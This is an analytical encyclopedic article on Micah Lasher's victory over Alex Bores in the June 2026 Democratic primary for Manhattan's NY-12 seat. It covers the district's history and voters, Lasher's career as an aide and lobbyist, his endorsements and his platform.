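# Micah Lasher's win in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District

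## The Manhattan seat, the candidates and the rules of the primary

Micah Lasher, a member of the New York State Assembly, won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District (NY-12) on June 23, 2026, with 38.9% of the vote. Alex Bores, a fellow Assembly member, came second with 34.9%. The district covers the middle of Manhattan, and Jerry Nadler, who had sat in Congress since 1992, was giving up the seat. The primary was one of the most expensive on record, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). This was partly because groups funded by rival parts of the AI industry spent heavily for and against Bores, who had sponsored a New York law on AI safety.

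### The district and its 2022 merger

NY-12 stretches across Manhattan from the FDR Drive on the East River to the West Side Highway on the Hudson. The Jewish Press puts its northern edge at West 114th Street and East 98th Street, on either side of Central Park, and its southern end near Gramercy Park, around East 20th Street. The district includes the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and all of Midtown.

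Until 2022 the two sides of Central Park were in different districts. Nadler represented the Upper West Side in the old 10th, where a thin, winding strip connected the neighborhood to lower Manhattan and Brooklyn. Carolyn Maloney represented the Upper East Side in the old 12th, which crossed the East River into Brooklyn and Queens. The map that Democrats in Albany drew after the 2020 census kept the two neighborhoods apart. It also moved what West Side Rag (2022) called a "sliver" of the Upper West Side, from 59th to 84th Street along the park, from Nadler's district to Maloney's, allegedly to help Maloney in the coming primary.

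The state's highest court threw out that map in April 2022 and ordered a special master, an outside expert working for the court, to draw another. The special master, Carnegie Mellon University researcher Jonathan Cervas, cut the strip off the 10th and put both sides of the park into a single district, which lost its pieces of Brooklyn and Queens. A judge approved the new map shortly before midnight on May 20 (Tannenhauser, 2022, *Revised New York State Congressional Electoral Map Formally Approved*). It left two senior Democrats, both committee chairs, competing for one seat.

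Nadler won the August 23, 2022 primary with 49,744 votes (55.4%), ahead of Maloney with 21,916 (24.4%) and Suraj Patel with 17,011 (19.0%), according to Ballotpedia's *New York's 12th Congressional District election, 2026*. Patel had nearly beaten Maloney two years earlier. Nadler had campaigned partly as the last Jewish member of New York City's House delegation, according to JTA's *Jerry Nadler wins primary for NYC House seat*, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had endorsed him. There was no Democratic primary in 2024 because the state cancels a primary when only one candidate qualifies. The 2026 race was therefore only the second in which Democrats from both sides of Central Park chose a House nominee together.

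Some local observers took the 2022 result as proof that the West Side wins such contests, but Bores pointed out in Our Town's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) that Nadler had carried the East Side too. In the same article, the political consultant Hank Sheinkopf said that the district "was originally cut to benefit" Nadler. But Gothamist reported at the time that Cervas had paid no attention to where incumbents lived, and the new lines put Nadler at real risk of losing the seat.

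### Who votes there

Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, according to state registration figures cited in Campbell and Wuthmann's (2026) *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*. Kamala Harris beat Donald Trump there by 80.8% to 17.2% in 2024, according to Inside Elections' *New York 12th District*. The Cook Partisan Voting Index rates NY-12 at D+33, meaning its presidential vote is 33 points more Democratic than the nation's. It is the most Democratic seat in New York and ties for ninth among the most lopsided districts of either party, so Nadler was overstating slightly when he called it the safest Democratic seat in the country.

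Voters in the district's primaries are much older than its residents. The median resident is about 40. Voters aged 50 and over cast 72–74% of the ballots in recent congressional primaries, according to *New Analysis*, a study of the voter file that the polling firm Gotham Polling & Analytics carried out for AARP, the membership organization for older Americans. The district has more than 322,000 active Democratic voters, of whom nearly 94,000, or about 29%, are 65 or older. The firm projected that 70,000 to 85,000 people would vote in June 2026, 65–75% of them over 50.

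AARP has an obvious interest in telling candidates to court older voters. Its study found that 63.6% of the district's voters aged 65 and over had at some point voted in a congressional primary, against 9.7% of those aged 18 to 29. But some of the younger group had never had the chance, since anyone who turned 18 after August 2022 had no House primary to vote in if they stayed in the district. The turnout projection also proved too low. On election night, with 87% of ballots counted, The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* reported 40,106 votes for Lasher, a 39.1% share, which implies a turnout of more than 100,000. Still, the age pattern of earlier primaries comes from the voter file, and it was the best guide the campaigns had. PoliticsNY's *Crowded NY-12 race to replace Nadler may be decided by older voters* (2026) explained that it was unclear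 in the spring whether the young people who had turned out at record rates for the 2025 mayoral race would come back for a House primary.

The district is rich and very well educated by national standards. Population Review's statistical compilation, *New York's 12th Congressional District*, puts median household income at $147,255 and the share of adults with at least a bachelor's degree at 80.2%. The site's racial breakdown is plainly faulty, so its other figures are best read as approximate. About two-thirds of households rent, and the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *New York Congressional District Data Profile NY-12* counts 43,068 renter households, 17% of the total, as extremely low-income. The coalition also calculates that a household needs $142,717 a year to afford a typical two-bedroom rental in the district, close to the district's median household income.

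NY-12 probably has the largest Jewish population of any congressional district, though there is no exact count because the census does not ask about religion. In the Washington Examiner's *Will this Upper West Side-based House district elect a full-throated Israel supporter?* (2026), Halie Soifer, who runs the Jewish Democratic Council of America, estimated that the district has 180,000 Jewish voters, or 23% of the electorate. Those figures are consistent only if "electorate" means all residents, including children, because 180,000 is 23% of about 783,000, and only about 339,000 people in the district voted for president in 2024. The Forward, as quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, gave an estimate that is more useful for a primary, saying that Jews make up about 30% of the district's Democratic primary voters.

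Jewish Insider describes many of these voters as liberal Zionists, and the district's vote for mayor in November 2025 fits that description. Zohran Mamdani, a left-wing Democrat and severe critic of Israel, won the city, but Jewish Insider's *Crowded field of Democrats seeks to win over Jewish voters* (2025) noted that former governor Andrew Cuomo carried NY-12. The district is overwhelmingly Democratic but did not favor the party's left wing in that race.

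### Nadler's retirement and the open seat

Nadler, then 78 and in his 17th full term, announced on September 2, 2025 that he would not run again. In a New York Times interview published the night before, he explained that watching Joe Biden's 2024 campaign had shown "the necessity for generational change in the party". CBS News' *Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler to retire from Congress* adds context that his retirement statement omits. In December 2024, Nadler had stepped down as the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee after a younger colleague, Jamie Raskin, sought the post. By the summer of 2025, a 26-year-old challenger, Liam Elkind, was running for Nadler's seat. Nadler did not tell the Times who he wanted to succeed him, but he later endorsed Lasher, who had once worked for him.

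Whoever won the Democratic primary would almost certainly go to Congress. The main election forecasters all rated the November general election Solid or Safe Democratic, their most confident category. Nadler had won the previous general election by 80.3% to 19.4%. The Republican candidate for 2026, a Midtown attorney named Caroline Shinkle, had about $74,000 on hand at the time of the June primary. Most New York districts lean so far toward one party that the primaries settle most of the state's House delegation, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*.

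### The candidates

The open, safely Democratic seat drew many candidates, and getting on the ballot was not hard. A candidate needed signatures from 5% of the party's voters in the district or 1,250 signatures, whichever was less, which in a district this Democratic meant 1,250. Nine Democrats were running in January 2026. Several, including the broadcaster Jami Floyd and the gun-control activist Cameron Kasky, were no longer running by June, and the final ballot had eight names. By April, Lasher, Bores, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway were ahead of the other four in polling, fundraising and local press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*.

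Lasher, 44, represented part of the West Side in the Assembly and had been an aide to Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul.

Bores, 35 at the start of the year, had represented part of the East Side in the Assembly since his election in 2022. Before that, he worked in the software industry as an engineer and manager. His campaign centered on restricting AI. In the Assembly, he sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law that puts safety and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most advanced AI models.

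Schlossberg, a writer and social media personality in his early thirties, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy and previously worked at the State Department. Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, co-founded the Lincoln Project, which campaigns against Trump, and ran almost entirely on a promise to fight him from Congress.

Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher from the West Side, was less well known than those four. The other candidates on the ballot were Laura Dunn, a civil rights attorney; Patrick Timmins, a lawyer; and Christopher Diep, a software engineer.

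People who expected another contest between the East Side and the West Side paid attention to where the candidates came from. Bores and Diep were East Siders, and Schlossberg had grown up there before moving to Chelsea. Sheinkopf thought they would divide the East Side vote and give Lasher an edge. But Schwalbe, Dunn and Timmins were West Siders like Lasher, so a split vote could in principle have hurt him as well. Neither front-runner wanted to be the candidate of one side. Lasher, born on the East Side and raised on the West, opened a campaign office across from Stuyvesant Town, a big apartment complex on the East Side. Bores canvassed parents at morning drop-off outside an Upper West Side school.

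### How the primary worked

New York holds closed primaries, so only a party's registered voters can vote in its primary. Republicans and unaffiliated voters therefore could not vote in the Democratic primary, which would in practice decide who represented them.

Each Democrat could vote for one candidate, and whoever had the most votes won. Some states hold a runoff between the top two if no candidate reaches 50%, but New York does not do so for Congress. A year earlier, the same voters had used ranked-choice voting, which New York City uses in primaries for mayor and other city offices but which does not apply to federal races. Under that system, voters rank several candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone wins.

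A candidate could therefore win with a plurality, the most votes but possibly well short of half. With eight names on the ballot, the theoretical minimum was just over 12.5%. The Washington Examiner suggested in January, when there were nine candidates, that about 20% might be enough. Maloney had won renomination with a plurality in 2020, under the old district lines, taking 42.7% to Patel's 39.3%. A voter whose favorite is running fourth has to decide whether to stay loyal or switch to one of the leaders, and polls showing who the leaders are can affect that decision. Because the ballots record no second choices, the returns cannot show whether the 61.1% of voters who chose someone other than Lasher would have united behind Bores in a two-way race.

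Federal law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate's campaign, but not how much a donor may give to a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, through mailers for example, but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Outside spending is money spent for or against a candidate by groups other than the candidates' own campaigns. In NY-12 it came to more than $39 million by primary night, and Campbell and Wuthmann traced over half of that to committees funded by AI executives.

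## Micah Lasher's career before the race, 1998 to 2025

Micah Lasher had held elected office for less than nine months when he entered the race for Nadler's seat in September 2025, but he had worked in New York politics since 1998, mostly as a consultant, lobbyist and senior aide. He campaigned on that experience, which also drew most of the criticism against him.

### Early campaigns and Nadler's office

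Before becoming a political aide, Lasher was a child magician who performed on NBC's *Today* show and published a 224-page book of tricks at 14. In 1996, while a student at Stuyvesant, a selective public high school in Manhattan, he joined Nadler's political club, according to Politico's *Who is Micah Lasher, Nadler’s heir apparent?* (2025).

Lasher worked on his first campaign two years later, at 16. He helped elect Eric Schneiderman, another West Sider, to the State Senate, according to The New York Times' *Lasher, Nadler’s Protégé, Says He Is Running to Succeed His Mentor* (2025). By 17 he was informally advising Scott Stringer, then a member of the Assembly, and at 19 he ran Brad Hoylman-Sigal's 2001 campaign for the City Council. Schneiderman later became state attorney general, Stringer city comptroller and Hoylman-Sigal Manhattan borough president, so this early work gave Lasher some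 lasting connections.

Profiles of Lasher still mention a leaflet he helped design in 2001 for Mark Green, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for mayor. It reprinted a New York Post cartoon of a rival, Fernando Ferrer, kissing the Rev. Al Sharpton's backside. Green won the nomination but, without a united party behind him, narrowly lost the election to Michael Bloomberg. Lasher was accused of racism over the leaflet and later apologized, according to The Forward's *From Jewish teen magician to congressional contender*. In The New York Times' *Bloomberg’s Man in Albany Is Young but Seasoned* (2010), he called it "something that I deeply regret being a part of" and emphasized his inexperience at the time.

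While still at New York University, Lasher helped found the consulting firm now known as SKDK. Chalkbeat's *Micah Lasher, a Stuy alum, takes over as DOE's chief lobbyist* (2009) dates the founding to 2002. The firm advised politicians, unions and nonprofits on communications and became one of the most prominent in the city. Lasher helped manage 76 campaigns there, about three-quarters of which won.

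He then worked for Nadler from 2007 to about January 2009, though sources disagree about when he started. The Forward reports that he became a special assistant to the congressman in 2007, and reports from the time support that date. In January 2009, Chalkbeat described Lasher as "fresh off a stint" in Nadler's office. A year later, a city press release reprinted in Chalkbeat's *Magical wunderkind lobbyist Micah Lasher gets promoted* (2010) listed the Nadler job and the consulting firm as his work before he joined the city. But Saltonstall (2026), in *An Interview With the UWS Elected Official Running to Represent the UWS*, writes that Lasher got his start in politics as an aide to Nadler, which would put the job in the 1990s, and Politico reports that the two began working closely together more than two decades ago. These earlier dates probably refer to the political club and to campaign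 work for Nadler's allies.

### Bloomberg's lobbyist

In January 2009, Lasher became chief lobbyist for the city's Department of Education. His main task was to save mayoral control, a 2002 law that had put the mayor in charge of the city's schools and was due to expire that June. The Legislature renewed it over the summer. The department promoted Lasher in September, according to Chalkbeat's *Tweed gets a new director of public affairs*. In January 2010, after Lasher had turned the job down three times, Bloomberg made him director of state legislative affairs, the city's chief lobbyist in Albany.

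The post mattered because New York City needs the state's approval for much of what it wants to do. Lasher and a staff of eight read every significant bill and wrote a memo on each, yellow for support and pink for opposition. He also had to repair relations with legislators whom Bloomberg had insulted. A spokesman for the Senate Democrats told the Times that Lasher could "go to war with you on Monday and break bread with you on Tuesday".

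In the spring of 2010, Lasher stayed up all night helping to write a bill to allow more charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently of the school district. In the morning, an angry charter advocate emailed him about a provision he had missed, which would have stripped the State University of New York of its power to approve charters. Lasher spent two hours on the phone brokering a deal among lawmakers, the governor and the mayor to restore that power, and the Assembly passed the bill an hour later. He was also pushing a bill to end seniority protection for teachers, though it had little chance of passing.

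Besides his work on schools for Bloomberg, Lasher organized the city's lobbying for same-sex marriage and negotiated the city's takeover of Governors Island and Brooklyn Bridge Park from the state, according to his campaign's *Platform and Policies*.

### StudentsFirstNY and the argument over schools

Lasher left city government in 2012 to become the first executive director of StudentsFirstNY, the state branch of an advocacy group founded by Michelle Rhee, a former head of Washington's public schools. Bloomberg's final term was nearly over, and StudentsFirstNY wanted the mayoral candidates to keep his education policies, including closing schools that the city judged to be failing and placing charter schools inside public school buildings. The board included Rhee, Bloomberg's former schools chancellor Joel Klein, and the hedge fund managers Paul Tudor Jones and Dan Loeb. Lasher stayed for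 about a year. Chalkbeat's *As Micah Lasher exits, next steps for StudentsFirstNY up in air* reported that it was unclear how much influence the group had gained, and that some candidates had rejected it entirely.

The group's donations are awkward for a Democrat. In 2012 its political action committee gave $50,000 to the Republicans' State Senate campaign committee and $25,000 to Governor Andrew Cuomo, according to Chalkbeat's *Cuomo, GOP were StudentsFirstNY's top recipients in 2012*. It also gave $5,000 each to the Independent Democratic Conference (IDC) and its leader, Jeff Klein. The IDC was a group of breakaway Democratic senators who shared power with the Republicans, which kept the other Democrats out of power. Such donations were not unusual in Albany. The state teachers' union also gave the Senate Republicans two $25,000 checks, a small part of its $4.5 million in political spending.

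Diane Ravitch, an education historian and prominent opponent of charter schools, has criticized Lasher's record in two elections. During Lasher's 2016 State Senate campaign, she published an attack on him by Tory Frye, a parent activist in Upper Manhattan, in *Why Robert Jackson Should Be Elected to the State Senate* (2016). Frye argued that Lasher had built a career on policies that undermined public schools, including closures, cuts to school budgets and the use of test scores to judge teachers. Frye also wrote that Lasher's campaign literature left out his job at StudentsFirstNY and that he had removed it from his LinkedIn page. A group of parents also complained that Lasher had refused to fill out their candidate survey, according to NYC Public School Parents' *NYC Kids PAC endorses Gustavo Rivera, Robert Jackson* (2016).

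In 2026, Ravitch urged readers to vote for Bores and called Lasher "no friend to public schools", partly for helping get the state's limit on charter schools "lifted repeatedly". Lasher did help raise the limit, but while he was the city's lobbyist, the Legislature raised it only once, in 2010.

Lasher had answered this sort of criticism in 2012, when he called StudentsFirstNY a union for students and argued that the teachers' union did not always have the same interests as schoolchildren. By 2026, his campaign was emphasizing other parts of his record. It said he had helped create two public schools in the district, Frank McCourt High School and P.S. 452, and had worked as Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director to get city schools the full state funding they were due after the Campaign for Fiscal Equity lawsuit. These points answer the charge that he is hostile to public schools, but they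 do not show whether he still supports expanding charters.

### The attorney general's office and the 2016 defeat

In March 2013, Schneiderman, by then attorney general, hired Lasher as chief of staff. According to Lasher's campaign, he helped launch investigations into what Exxon Mobil and the coal company Peabody had told the public about climate change, and the office acted against 20 school districts that were blocking the children of undocumented immigrants from enrolling. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an office's work is due to its chief of staff. Lasher left before Schneiderman resigned in 2018 over abuse allegations.

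Lasher first ran for office in 2016, for Schneiderman's old State Senate seat, which covered the West Side from Chelsea to Inwood and part of the Bronx. Pichardo (2016), in *AG Eric Schneiderman's Chief of Staff Joins Race for State Senate Seat*, reported that Lasher already had endorsements from Nadler, Stringer and several City Council members. Lasher promised stronger rent laws, new middle-income housing and an end to state income tax for public school teachers. He also called for a "truly progressive Democratic majority" in the Senate, although StudentsFirstNY had given money to opponents of such a majority when he ran the group.

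He lost the Democratic primary by 294 votes. Marisol Alcantara, whom the IDC supported, won with 8,469 votes (32.7%), according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher*. Lasher had 8,175 (31.6%) and Robert Jackson, a former City Council member, had 7,936 (30.6%). Lasher was third on election night with almost 95% of precincts reporting, according to West Side Rag.

Steven Romalewski, a mapping expert at the City University of New York, found that the vote had split along racial lines. Alcantara won the same areas that had just backed her ally Adriano Espaillat for Congress. In DNAinfo's *Espaillat's Win Another Blow to Harlem's Black Political Power* (2016), Romalewski said that slightly broader support for Lasher or Jackson would have changed the outcome. The winner needed only a plurality, as in NY-12 ten years later, but in 2016 that rule worked against Lasher.

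### Sidewalk Labs and the governor's office

From 2017 to 2020, Lasher headed policy and communications at Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, that tried to improve cities with new technology. Its main project was Sidewalk Toronto, a plan to rebuild part of that city's neglected eastern waterfront. The plan involved gathering data in public spaces, and many people in Toronto objected to the prospect of surveillance by a sister company of Google.

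Sidewalk Labs replied that it did not intend to own the data and would give control of it to an independent body, the Civic Data Trust. Lasher's job put him in charge of making the company's case. The proposal addressed who would control the data, but did less to address the concerns of people who did not want a company to collect it at all. Alphabet canceled the project in 2020, before the trust could be tested, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

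Lasher managed Stringer's unsuccessful campaign for mayor in 2021, and that November Hochul appointed him director of policy. He left the post in January 2024 to run for the Assembly, according to Columbia Spectator's *Micah Lasher Wins Primary for State Assembly District 69*.

This was probably his most influential job. The New York State Assembly's *Biography* of Lasher credits him with a leading role in writing the gun laws that followed the 2022 mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. These laws include a requirement for background checks on people buying ammunition. He also worked on protections for abortion patients and providers, on tying the minimum wage to inflation, and on a $1 billion mental health plan that included 1,000 psychiatric beds and 3,500 units of supportive housing. The Legislature did not pass another plan he worked on, Hochul's proposal to override local zoning and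 build hundreds of thousands of homes.

### In the Assembly

Daniel O'Donnell, who had represented the 69th Assembly District for more than 20 years, did not seek reelection in 2024. The district covers much of the Upper West Side and all of Morningside Heights. Nadler, many other local officials and the district's three Democratic clubs endorsed Lasher for the seat, while O'Donnell supported Eli Northrup. Lasher won the five-way primary with 7,410 votes (52.6%) to Northrup's 4,839 (34.4%). Most accounts give his share as 53%, including *Micah Lasher Wins UWS Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary* (Tannenhauser, 2024), published the morning after the vote. Lasher had no Republican opponent in November.

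Lasher took office in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the White House, and much of his legislation was meant to replace federal protections that he expected Trump to weaken. His first significant bill addressed housing discrimination. Under the federal Fair Housing Act's "disparate impact" standard, a landlord's policy can be illegal if it does unjustified harm to one racial group in particular, even without proof that the landlord meant to discriminate. Such proof is hard to find because landlords rarely put a discriminatory motive in writing. State law was weaker on this point, and the Trump administration was retreating from enforcing the federal rule. The bill, which the Legislature passed in June 2025, put the standard into state law so that tenants and the state attorney general could bring such cases without relying on federal law.

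Lasher also worked with Attorney General Letitia James on the FAIR Business Practices Act. New York's main consumer protection law had banned deceptive business practices but not unfair or abusive ones, so a lender that openly disclosed a ruinous loan term could argue that it had not deceived anyone. The new act lets the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices too. Lasher describes it as the first law of its kind in the state in 45 years (Walsh, 2026, *Micah Lasher Says Fighting Trump Is Not Enough*).

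He also helped pass a law that requires every college to have a coordinator for Title VI, the part of the federal Civil Rights Act that bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The coordinators deal with discriminatory harassment, and Lasher's campaign presented the law as a response to antisemitism.

After Texas Republicans moved to redraw their state's congressional map, Lasher and Michael Gianaris, the deputy leader of the State Senate, introduced a constitutional amendment that would let New York redraw its own map if another state did so mid-decade. Lasher also wrote a bill to help small grocers get fair prices from suppliers and another to speed up the removal of sidewalk scaffolding. He co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act.

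### The charge of being an insider

Jewish Insider described Lasher as a "longtime Democratic insider", and Walsh noted that critics saw him as the face of the establishment. The "insider" description is fair, since he had worked for a mayor, an attorney general and a governor, and the Assembly seat was the only elected office he had held.

Lasher argued that this was a reason to vote for him. He told Saltonstall that nobody else in the race had made change on as many important issues, and added, "The work of change is still work. I know how to do that work." Nadler made a similar case, telling Walsh that the district wanted someone "serious and wonky". Daniel Squadron, a former state senator who runs a group that helps elect Democratic state legislators, told Walsh that no state legislator in the country had been more effective at pushing back against Trump. But Squadron has been Lasher's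 friend for more than 20 years.

Lasher's experience is easier to establish than his convictions. He lobbied against teachers' seniority rights for Bloomberg and later ran for the State Senate promising teachers a tax cut. Lobbyists and chiefs of staff carry out other people's policies, so those jobs are weak evidence of what he believed. The bills he chose to write in the Assembly are better evidence, but he had served only eight months there when Nadler announced his retirement.

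## How Lasher built his coalition, September 2025 to June 2026

Lasher entered the race on September 15, 2025, two weeks after the news of Nadler's retirement. He was the second Democrat to enter, after Liam Elkind (Saltonstall, 2025, *Micah Lasher, UWS Assemblymember, Announces Bid to Succeed Jerry Nadler in Congress*). The New York Times had already reported that Nadler planned to support Lasher eventually, so West Side politicians could back him early without worrying that Nadler would prefer someone else. Bloomberg and Hochul, who are more moderate than most West Side activists, backed him in March and April.

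### The West Side officials

On September 22, Lasher announced his first five endorsements, from Assembly member Linda Rosenthal, City Council members Gale Brewer and Shaun Abreu, Scott Stringer, and former Manhattan borough president Ruth Messinger. All five were close to Nadler. According to City & State's *Upper West Side elected officials back Micah Lasher’s congressional run* (2025), the endorsements were further evidence that Lasher would inherit Nadler's base on the Upper West Side, which has traditionally dominated Manhattan politics because it has so many reliable voters.

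Mark Levine, the borough president and incoming city comptroller, endorsed Lasher on November 13. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, Levine's incoming successor, had already endorsed him, according to City & State's *Mark Levine endorses Assembly Member Micah Lasher in NY-12* (2025). Brewer and Stringer had held the same office, and Lasher now had the support of five past, present or future borough presidents. All of them had won Manhattan-wide elections and were familiar names on the East Side too.

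Many of these endorsers appealed to the same voters, so each new endorsement probably helped less than the last. But local officials also have volunteers and ties to the neighborhood Democratic clubs, whose members knock on doors and collect signatures. City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* (2026) reported that the West Side Democrats, a powerful club, backed Lasher. Walsh reported that most of the district's party organizations supported him and named the Village Independent Democrats among them. Greenwich Village is in the neighboring 10th District, so that club could help Lasher more by canvassing than through its members' votes.

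Two former rivals, Elkind and Erik Bottcher, also endorsed Lasher after leaving the race. Bottcher, who had represented Chelsea on the City Council, had been a serious contender and raised over $600,000 in the first 24 hours of his campaign. Deborah Glick, the first openly gay member of the State Legislature, endorsed Lasher in December, according to City & State's *Glick endorses Lasher for NY-12* (2025). Daniel Garodnick, the head of the City Planning Commission and a former Council member for part of the East Side, also endorsed him.

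Nydia Velázquez's endorsement could reassure progressives who distrusted Bloomberg. She had few constituents in Manhattan, but the Brooklyn and Queens district she was retiring from was the most left-wing congressional district in New York, according to City & State's *The 2026 NYC congressional primaries to watch* (2026).

### Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul

Nadler made his endorsement official in a video on February 9, 2026. He said no other candidate came close to Lasher's record, "not just on one issue, but across the many fronts" where Democrats had to improve (Saltonstall, 2026, *Jerry Nadler Officially Endorses UWS Assemblymember Micah Lasher as His Successor*). The "one issue" was presumably AI, the center of Bores's campaign. Hochul used almost the same words two months later, so the campaign probably wanted its supporters to repeat this line.

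Nadler had a 67% approval rating among NY-12 voters, according to *Jerry Nadler Is Still Campaigning* (Nichols, 2026), and he was still asking for votes for Lasher on the Upper West Side two days before the primary. He had explained his retirement to the Times in terms of generational change, and he also told Walsh that he would not have retired without a successor he trusted. His support also helped Lasher counter Schlossberg's national connections. Shortly before Nadler's announcement, people close to Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had said that she planned to endorse Schlossberg.

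Bloomberg endorsed Lasher on March 12 and praised his proven experience in government, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026). Bloomberg could help Lasher appeal to moderate and business-minded Democrats, and he could pay to reach them. Jewish Insider put his spending on Lasher's behalf at $10 million.

Hochul followed with an endorsement on April 13. Her statement emphasized that Lasher knew "how to use the legislative process to make meaningful change", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul endorses former staffer Micah Lasher in packed primary* (2026). Schneiderman also endorsed him, though Schneiderman's resignation over abuse allegations made his support less useful. Every elected official whom Lasher had served as a senior aide in government now supported him. This was good evidence that he had done those jobs well, but it did not weaken the charge that he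 was an insider.

### A platform for Bloomberg's allies and West Side progressives

When Lasher announced his candidacy, he said that Democrats needed "our own Project 2026", a play on Project 2025, the conservative plan for Trump's second term. He then published one, and in *Candidate Answers to JOLDC* he described it as a 65-page plan and said that no other candidate had anything as detailed. The first part covers what House Democrats could do while in the minority, the second lists investigations for a Democratic majority to open, and the third identifies laws that Congress should change to keep later presidents from repeating Trump's conduct.

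A House minority can propose amendments in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of House debates, and file discharge petitions. A discharge petition forces a vote on a bill the leadership is holding back, but it needs 218 signatures, so the minority has to win over some members of the majority. These methods can delay and embarrass a president's party more easily than they can defeat it. A House majority has much more power because it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Micah Lasher's campaign promised "the most aggressive oversight hearings in U.S. history" on subjects including abuses by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the cost of tariffs to families, vaccine policy and the politicization of the Justice Department.

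Lasher's attention to procedure sometimes made him seem less combative than his rivals. At a forum on April 15, he said he wanted Trump impeached but that it would be impossible, according to the West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026). Schlossberg replied, "We should do hard things." Lasher later told Walsh that he would vote to impeach Trump in the House, where a simple majority is enough. He doubted that the Senate would remove Trump, because that takes a two-thirds vote and, by his count, 17 Republicans would have to join the Democrats. He also mentioned constituents who feared that impeachment would take over a new Democratic majority's agenda.

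Lasher's own economic agenda was large. He told Saltonstall that his first bills would be one on voting rights and one to double the federal minimum wage, from $7.25 an hour to $14.50, and tie it to inflation. New York City's minimum was already $17, so few workers in the district would have gained directly. He also described to Walsh a federal guarantee of help with a first job, a first home and the first year of parenthood. It would include paid national service, down payment assistance with an equivalent for renters, and paid family leave. Walsh liked the idea but called it "fantastically expensive".

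Lasher wanted the federal government, which he called an "absentee landlord" of public housing, to repair that housing and spend more on affordable homes. He also wanted Washington to use transportation and infrastructure money to push states and cities to allow more construction. Conway objected at the April forum that Trump would never sign a bill to increase the housing supply. That is a fair objection to any promise of quick results, and it applies to most of Lasher's economic program.

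Two other positions put him well to the left of Bloomberg. Lasher supported Medicare for All "or a similar universal plan", while Bloomberg had opposed Medicare for All when he ran for president in 2020. Lasher also promised to fight to abolish ICE. In January 2026, after a federal officer killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, Lasher spent two days there at protests and in meetings with legislators and mutual aid groups. He also made an economic case for immigration, telling Saltonstall that New York City's population would not have grown in any year without it.

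The platform could hold these groups together partly because they already agreed on a lot. Bloomberg and West Side liberals both wanted stricter gun laws and action on climate change, and Lasher had served on the board of Everytown, the gun safety organization that Bloomberg helped found. Lasher's phrase "a similar universal plan" also left room for Democrats who wanted to keep private insurance, and his housing program offered both public spending and fewer obstacles for builders. Supporters could also praise him for different reasons. On his campaign's *Endorsements* page, Messinger calls him a "strong progressive" who takes on powerful interests, while Brewer commends his work on scaffolding, illegal cannabis stores and dangerous e-bikes.

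This appeal reached two environmental groups that backed opposing candidates in other districts. Third Act is a group for activists over 60, and older people cast most of the primary votes in the 12th District. Its New York City branch's *June 23 Primary Endorsements* backed Lasher along with two challengers from the left, Brad Lander in the 10th District and Darializa Avila Chevalier in the 13th. The New York League of Conservation Voters (NYLCV) also endorsed Lasher, but it backed the incumbents whom Lander and Avila Chevalier were trying to unseat.

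Lasher refused donations from corporate political action committees and promised to reduce the influence of big money in politics, while Bloomberg was spending millions to elect him. This did not break the pledge on corporate donations, because Bloomberg is an individual and was spending independently, but it was harder to reconcile with the broader promise.

### Israel and Jewish voters

Lasher is Jewish, calls himself a Zionist, and ran in what is probably the country's most Jewish congressional district. But Israel divided the leading candidates less in NY-12 than in the city's other contested House primaries. In those races, according to The Forward, at least one of the two front-runners accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and wanted conditions on American military aid. Lasher and Bores both described themselves as pro-Israel and opposed to Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and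 neither supported blocking weapons sales.

Both instead wanted the government to apply the Leahy Law, an existing law that bars American military assistance to foreign military units that violate human rights with impunity, to every country. The law lets the government cut off an offending unit while continuing to help the rest of that country's armed forces. Lasher opposed conditions that singled out Israel and supported American money for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system. His position offered something to voters angry about the war, but it would change policy only if the government enforced the law against Israeli units.

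Schlossberg called this an "insufficient answer". He wanted to block sales of offensive weapons but keep funding Iron Dome, and he was the only one of the four leading candidates who supported conditions on aid or a halt to any weapons sales. Israel came up again on June 9, when Lasher, Bores, Schlossberg, Conway and Schwalbe debated at Baruch College. PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* reported that they clashed over it, though Bores faced the most sustained attacks that night.

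Lasher had more to say about antisemitism at home. In November 2025, protesters outside Park East Synagogue on the Upper East Side chanted "globalize the intifada". Lasher said people who called for an intifada outside a synagogue were trying to frighten Jews, not protesting peacefully. He introduced a state bill to create buffer zones around houses of worship, and Bores supported it. Lasher did not fully equate anti-Zionism with antisemitism, but said that "often when you see one you see the other".

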